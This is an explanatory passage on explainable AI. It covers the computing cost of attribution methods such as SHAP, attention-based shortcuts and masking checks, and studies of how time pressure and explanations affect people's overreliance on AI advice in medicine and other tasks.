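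Computing explanations becomes a serious bottleneck with larger models. The language models in Delaunay's study answer typed questions, such as how urgent a patient's case is, without generating text. On an AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT, one run took between 23 ms and 835 ms, depending on the model. The fastest model was a hybrid of convolutions and attention. A SHAP explanation based on 512 combinations of words took 13 to 54 s on the five fast models and 290 s on a slower one. Leave-one-out needs one run per word and one for the full text, so a 50-word note would take just over a second on the fastest model and about 43 s on the slowest.

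### Training a second model to predict the explanation

One way to avoid the delay is to do the slow calculations in advance. In a simple version, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) first estimates Shapley values for a set of training texts with a slow but stable method, then trains a language model to predict those values from the text alone. Explaining a new text then takes only one run of the language model. Researchers call this amortization because it spreads the initial computation over all later explanations.

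Cohen-Wang and colleagues made the second model very small by giving it the attention weights as inputs. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, and some follow the evidence much better than others. Their method learns one coefficient $\theta$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and scores part $i$ of the text as

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

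where $\alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the head gives to that part while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, they masked random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. The resulting scores predicted the effects of masking about as well as a method that needs at least 32 new runs for every explanation. A plain average over all the heads worked for some models and badly for others.

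Training took the equivalent of 64,000 model runs, so the method starts to save computing time overall after about 2,000 explanations. For a model that takes 5 ms a run, training would take a little over five minutes.

The trick does not help a hybrid with a single set of attention weights. Abdullah's model would have only one coefficient, and multiplying every weight by it would leave their ranking unchanged, or reverse it if the coefficient were negative. A designer would have to add other information, such as the hidden states or the readings.

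Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, masked random sets of regions, and measured the rank correlation between the effects an explanation predicted and the actual effects. For one eight-billion-parameter model, raw attention scored 0.40, only a little above the 0.31 for random scores. The learned version scored 0.72, about the same as AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation discussed earlier. The learned version took 0.024 s per ten tokens of text, compared with 2.6 s for AttnLRP and 0.020 s for raw attention. Training it took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

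So attention weights can contain a lot of information about influence that a heatmap of their average doesn't show. The comparison somewhat favours the learned version, because the test masks regions the same way its training did. Kang and colleagues also trained it only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable on wrong answers, which are usually the ones engineers are most interested in.

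Speeding up an explanation can also reduce accuracy more than it did in that study. *GRAIL* (2026) replaces a calculation that takes 17.9 s per heartbeat with a single run of a learned network, which is about a thousand times faster. The fast version's faithfulness score on heart recordings is 0.556, compared with 0.872 for the exact one. The paper describes the fast version as tracking the exact one, which is generous given that the score fell by over a third.

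All these methods have to be retrained whenever the decision model changes. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which proposes a learned method for models of physical systems, acknowledges that few people outside industry need enough explanations of one unchanged model to justify the training. A hospital that scores every patient every hour might need that many.

### Reusing explanations or computing them later

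When a model produces a new output every few seconds, consecutive explanations are often nearly the same. The data-centre system therefore keeps showing its last explanation and computes a new one only if the anomaly score moves unusually far from its recent average, the sensor readings start changing in an unusual way, or the old explanation has been shown for 60 readings (ten minutes).

In Rajkumar and colleagues' timing test, the system computed a new explanation for 17 of 101 readings and reused earlier ones for the rest, which cut the average time per reading from 63 ms to 9.75 ms. Each new explanation still took about 57 ms, and the system needs a new one precisely when the score jumps. Reuse therefore saves computing power but doesn't make the explanation of a new alarm arrive sooner. Readings came only every ten seconds, so even the version without batching would have kept up with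 a single stream. Reuse helps when one GPU has to serve many streams, because it could handle perhaps a thousand instead of 160.

Reusing an explanation risks showing one that is out of date. The system computed no new explanation during one of 13 temperature faults and one of 13 power faults. For the other 12 temperature faults, the first new explanation came an average of 34 s after the fault started. On one public set of server data, the system covered 75% of the faults, compared with 53% when the same number of explanations were computed at regular intervals. Rajkumar and colleagues label a reused explanation as context from an earlier event because it doesn't account for the latest change in the score.

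A designer can also show the output first and the explanation afterwards. In Basaran and Dressler's network, the predictor publishes its forecast, and a separate program then fetches the data and explains the forecast. Kang and colleagues explain one step of a model's reasoning in the background while the model writes the next.

Explaining only the alarms saves even more time. The sepsis model described earlier receives 48 hours of 40 variables, or 1,920 readings. At 5 ms a run, leave-one-out by reading would take 9.6 s per patient, or 2 hours and 40 minutes for 1,000 patients, which is far too long for an hourly update. If only 30 of them set off an alarm, the explanations would be ready in under five minutes. The nurse would get the alarm at once, but any response needed in the first few seconds would have to come before the explanation.

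### Using attention to choose what to mask

Attention weights can also save time by narrowing down which inputs to test. Kim and Canny (2017) built a driving model around this idea in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They argued that an attention layer has to let through everything that might matter, including bushes where road signs often stand, so that later layers can sort it out. On this view, a bright region on a heatmap is only a candidate for an explanation.

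Kim and Canny's hybrid model uses a convolutional network to turn each 80-by-160-pixel video frame into a grid of 200 vectors. Attention assigns a weight to each position in the grid, using the frame's vectors and the state of an LSTM after the previous frame. The model multiplies each vector by its weight and joins the results end to end, which they found more accurate than adding the results. The LSTM then helps to predict how sharply the car should turn. Since no recurrent encoder comes before the attention layer, each vector combines information only from the area of the frame that its convolutions cover.

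To check a heatmap, their program enlarges it to the size of the frame and scatters 500 random points over it, more densely where attention is high. A clustering algorithm groups the points into blobs. The program then sets all the pixels in one blob to zero, runs the model again and measures how much worse the steering prediction gets. If the blob makes no real difference, the program removes it from the map that the user sees. (The paper's introduction describes setting the blob's attention weights to zero instead, which would be a different test.)

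Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving from three sources. In the recordings from Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, 62% of the blobs were spurious. In those from a Hyundai research centre, 58% were. More than half of the highlighted regions would therefore have misled a passenger or an accident investigator.

The attention layer itself did not reduce accuracy. On the Comma.ai recordings, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.58 degrees for the same design without attention. On the Hyundai data, it was 1.18 to 1.25 degrees with attention and 1.57 without. On the third dataset, the results were practically equal.

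The shortlist can make masking fast enough for video. If a frame has five blobs and a run takes 5 ms, checking them takes 25 ms, which fits in the 50 ms between frames at 20 frames per second. Masking all 200 positions in turn would take a second.

The check can remove a region that attention highlighted by mistake, but it never tests the regions that attention missed. It can also remove regions that matter. If the left and right lane markings each provide enough information to steer by, masking either one alone changes little, so both may disappear from the map. Kim and Canny measured the loss of accuracy against what a human driver had done. A self-driving car has no such record, so a live version of the check would have to measure the change in the model's own output.

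A later study gives another reason not to show the raw map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network, and the resulting maps were too vague to make the network more interpretable.

Masking after attention is still in use. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) describes a model that recognises attributes of faces in video. It picks out the most relevant frame, blurs the 10% of image patches with the most attention, and checks whether the answer changes. It then blurs random regions of the same size, a control that Kim and Canny's procedure lacked. In the paper, a region counts as necessary if blurring it has more effect than blurring the random ones. This is a low bar, since even a slight difference is enough.

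For the jet-engine model, a shortlist of the five cycles with the largest weights would contain 85 readings. Masking those one at a time would take 425 ms instead of 2.55 s. But the shortlist is less reliable than in the driving model because the encoder is recurrent. In the three-step encoder from earlier, a shortlist based on attention would include step 3 but omit step 1, where an equal reading matters more. Masking step 3 would confirm that it matters without revealing the omission. Masking five whole cycles from outside the jet-engine shortlist would take another 25 ms and might reveal such an omission.

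## How people use highlighted inputs when time is short

People need time to read an explanation and decide whether to follow the model, however quickly a program computes it. When time is short, highlighted inputs help only if they let people tell good advice from bad before the deadline. Researchers usually measure failure as overreliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept. If a hospital model is wrong about ten patients and the nurse accepts six of those answers, overreliance is 60%. The accuracy of the nurse's decisions matters too, since a nurse who ignored every alarm would have no overreliance but would also ignore the correct alarms.

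### What a timer does

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to treat sick aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own set of rules, which participants had to combine to find the best medicine. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. As a reason, it gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules.

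In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some worked alone, some saw the advice immediately, some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their minds, and the rest got a random mix. Some people in each group also saw a timer for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien.

| Help | Accuracy, no timer / timer | Seconds per alien, no timer / timer | Overreliance, no timer / timer |
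|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mix | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Accuracy here gives half a point for choosing an inferior medicine, and accepting one on the AI's advice counts as overreliance. When people saw the advice first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only three. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points among people without advice, so relying on the AI was a fairly sensible response to the timer. At these speeds, a person under time pressure would score about 22 points in 20 minutes by seeing the advice first, 17 by answering before seeing it and 14 without it. But they would also lose about eight points to poor choices if they saw the advice first, compared with five if they answered first. Which design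 is better depends on how much harm a wrong treatment does.

Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. Those who overrelied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone, with or without a timer. Under time pressure, those who overrelied more did better than people working alone but no better than the AI. The difference between the groups is partly built into the split, because accepting the AI's wrong answers lowers accuracy. But people's habits were fairly stable. Their overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, and grouping them by their overreliance in the first half gave nearly the same result in the second half.

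On hard puzzles under the timer, answering before seeing the advice raised the overreliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other group was faster when they saw the advice first, and about as accurate. A system could perhaps learn from someone's early decisions whether to hold back its advice, but this analysis was exploratory and the experiment didn't test such a system.

An earlier experiment with 159 people switched a timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. The rise in overreliance when advice came first was not statistically significant. Hospital staff who alternate between rushed and quiet periods may behave more like these participants.

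Everyone who saw advice also saw the reason for it, so neither experiment shows whether the reason helped. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect of time pressure in a pathology task with 28 participants. An index of how far they moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The index combines good and bad advice, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that decisions got worse.

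### Highlighted words with a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared AI advice with and without explanations. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. One group saw only the advice, a second saw it with words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw it with a short reason written by ChatGPT.

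Each person worked under three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for every correct answer, the second also deducted 80 cents for every mistake, and the third paid 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. The time limit lowered accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review under the limit and 30 without it, so they rushed more than they needed to. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

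Haduong and Smith conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI. That doesn't quite fit their results. More reliance should have made people more likely to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice. Instead, in both groups with explanations, people under the time limit less often corrected a mistake by following good advice, and less often kept a right answer against bad advice. They seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. (Even this is uncertain, because the type of pressure significantly predicted accuracy but neither of the two rates.)

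The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, with little effect on accuracy.

The classifier's advice was right for half the reviews, so always following it was no better than guessing. LIME's highlights did little to help people judge the advice, since they marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review. Without added pressure, ChatGPT's reasons helped people respond better to both good and bad advice, even though ChatGPT had no connection to the classifier and could have justified either answer. Its explanations improved decisions without being faithful, a possibility Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about.

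### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it. A simple way to write the idea is that they choose the option with the lowest cost:

$$\min\{\,C_{\text{do}},\;C_{\text{check}},\;pL\,\}$$

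Here $C_{\text{do}}$ and $C_{\text{check}}$ are the effort of doing the task and of checking the answer, $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, and $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking less burdensome than either doing the task oneself or risking the loss from accepting the advice unchecked. It does not reduce overreliance if checking takes as much work as the task itself.

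One experiment tested whether highlighting a path reduced overreliance on AI, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, it reduced overreliance because following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze.

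As expected, overreliance depended on how much effort checking took. A path written out as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, average overreliance was zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as it should if people weigh effort against what they could lose.

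Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose one of five professions for each, with advice from a model that was right about 74% of the time. Half also saw LIME highlights on the words for and against the model's answer. The highlights reduced overreliance on the model when decisions were easy, but not when they were hard.

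The two results are compatible because "hard" means different things in the two studies. A larger maze takes more work to solve, but a reader can still check whether a suggested path goes through a wall. Zhang and colleagues called a biography hard if unaided readers disagreed about it. If the text could describe either a surgeon or another physician, highlighting "patients" doesn't settle the question, so the reader has nothing to check the advice against.

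Based on their coefficients, the benefit disappeared when only about 60% of unaided readers agreed on an answer. The evidence is modest. The change in benefit with difficulty was statistically significant ($p=0.039$), but none of the differences between the two groups were significant when the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard and accounted for people's answers without AI.

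### Explanations that make people less careful

An explanation can also change how much people feel they need to check a model's answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked another 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants saw a model's answers, and about half also saw SHAP values for each car's features. The researchers altered some of the inputs so that the model was right only half the time.

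Finding the AI more transparent was directly associated with being less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice (−0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice, adding 0.211 and 0.217, so the total association between transparency and accepting wrong advice was positive (0.173). In the cost account, trust makes $p$ seem smaller, and shared responsibility makes $L$ seem smaller.

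The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people may have reported more trust because they had already followed the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Over the 12 cars, participants on average gave up a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a mistake by following good advice 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

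People also skip explanations they don't expect to need. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when it confirmed their first choice. This saves effort, but people are then likely to miss errors they share with the model.

### What it costs to check 30 time steps

Suppose Abdullah's jet-engine model forecasts 40 remaining cycles, and the heatmap highlights the last five of the 30 cycles in the input window. The window contains 510 readings, 85 of them in the highlighted cycles. At one second per reading, an engineer could read the highlighted part in 85 seconds, compared with eight and a half minutes for the whole window.

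An engineer can't use a heatmap to check a forecast the way someone can check a route through a maze by looking for walls, because any pattern of colours is compatible with 40 remaining cycles. The engineer would have to judge from the readings how worn the engine is, which is the original task. Reading only the highlighted sixth of the data makes that task easier only if the other cycles don't matter. The heatmap may not show whether they do, because a recurrent encoder can carry information from those cycles into its states at the highlighted ones.

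To be a useful check, a heatmap must also look different when the model is wrong. Abdullah's five example heatmaps all highlighted the latest cycles. If 95% of good forecasts and 95% of bad ones produce that pattern, an engineer who spends time looking for it learns nothing about whether the forecast is good.

The heatmap could help the engineer find a few errors with little effort. If the brightest cycle contains a physically impossible sensor reading, the engineer may notice it and distrust the forecast. But an automatic check of the readings could find the same fault before the model ran, and it would not depend on the attention weights.

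A deadline makes this worse. With 30 seconds left, the engineer can't do the 85-second check or the full task, and can only accept the forecast, reject it or take a precaution that doesn't depend on it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) makes the related argument that explanations under time pressure can anchor operators to the model's framing of the problem. A nurse with time to look at only one hour of a patient's record will probably look at the highlighted one. If the evidence against the alarm is in another hour, the heatmap makes the nurse less likely to find it.

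### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The largest of these trials with professionals comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models. About half the clinicians also saw explanations.

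| Help | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps over the X-rays. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmaps therefore revealed something true about the model, but many clinicians still followed its advice. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted had to work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its answer.

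Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful effect remains possible. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no model.

Results from other specialists also suggest that the advice matters more than the highlights. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a gradient-based heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the scans again, since the three conditions came one after another.

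Wrong advice can do far more damage than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

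Experience may not always protect people from overrelying on AI. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians predicting the need for hospitalization agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average, and those with more years in practice agreed more. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the 86% doesn't measure overreliance because it includes agreement with correct advice.

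None of these experiments showed people attention weights, and they differed in how much the researchers knew about the faithfulness of what people saw instead.

| Experiment | What people saw | Was it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | A symptom leading to the medicine | Simulated AI, but the reason was checkable |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | A path through the maze | Simulated AI, but the path was checkable |
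| Haduong and Smith | LIME highlights or ChatGPT's reasons | LIME untested; ChatGPT's reasons unrelated to the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | LIME highlights | Untested, but the model was a simple one based on word counts |
| Matschak and colleagues | SHAP values | Untested |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmaps over X-rays | Pointed to irrelevant features, as the known bias would predict |

Pruthi and colleagues showed attention heatmaps to three student judges, who were misled by the deceptive weights, but asked them about the model's use of gender rather than whether to accept its answer. The effect of attention heatmaps on urgent decisions therefore has to be inferred from studies of other kinds of highlight. Those results are not encouraging, since even heatmaps that pointed to a real fault gave little protection to the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

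A hospital could test its own heatmap by giving some staff the real one and others a shuffled one. If staff decide equally well with the shuffled heatmap, the content of the real one isn't helping them. The test should include cases where the model is wrong, and the time limit should match the one on the ward. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a similar control. In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons for it, without telling the clinicians.

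### What operators and auditors need

A nurse responding to an alarm has one patient and perhaps a few minutes, so information is useful if it could change what the nurse does next. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), one nurse thought that a prompt about moving a patient to another bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted the way they already thought about a case. Such explanations would seem plausible to them, but a plausible heatmap can also make someone more confident in a wrong alarm.

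Evidence about the patient is often easier to check than evidence about the model. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), doctors saw 20 chest X-rays before and after an AI had annotated them for a collapsed lung, and said whether they would order a CT scan. A doctor can look at a marked spot and see whether the edge of the lung is there. A sepsis alarm might similarly include a note that lactate rose from 2 to 4 in three hours. The nurse can confirm this with another blood test, and the rise is real whether or not the model used it to trigger the alarm.

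Showing how uncertain the model is may help too, but it can also lead people to reject correct advice. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether prescriptions contained the right medicine. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty rejected more of the correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had suggested accepting. Those who saw only its answer tended to rely on it too much, especially when it missed an error. Needless rejections may be preferable to missed errors in a pharmacy with time for a second check, but not in an emergency.

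Engineers and auditors instead want to know whether the model works properly across many patients. They can wait hours for an explanation, so they can use leave-one-out or sampled Shapley values and repeat the calculation with several reference values. They need the explanation to be faithful, whether or not a nurse would find it convincing.

Auditors and engineers can also find faults that are nearly invisible in a single case. A clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' trial saw three predictions from biased models, while an auditor could plot a model's predictions for 1,000 patients by age and see a jump at 80 without a heatmap. An engineer can also retrain Kaji and colleagues' sepsis model without drug data to test its use of antibiotics, which a nurse can't do in the middle of a shift.

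For such an audit, the hospital has to save the readings the model received, its version, its output and the time of the alarm. It should also save what was on the screen, including any heatmap, because an investigator who later computes a better explanation will still need to know what the nurse saw.
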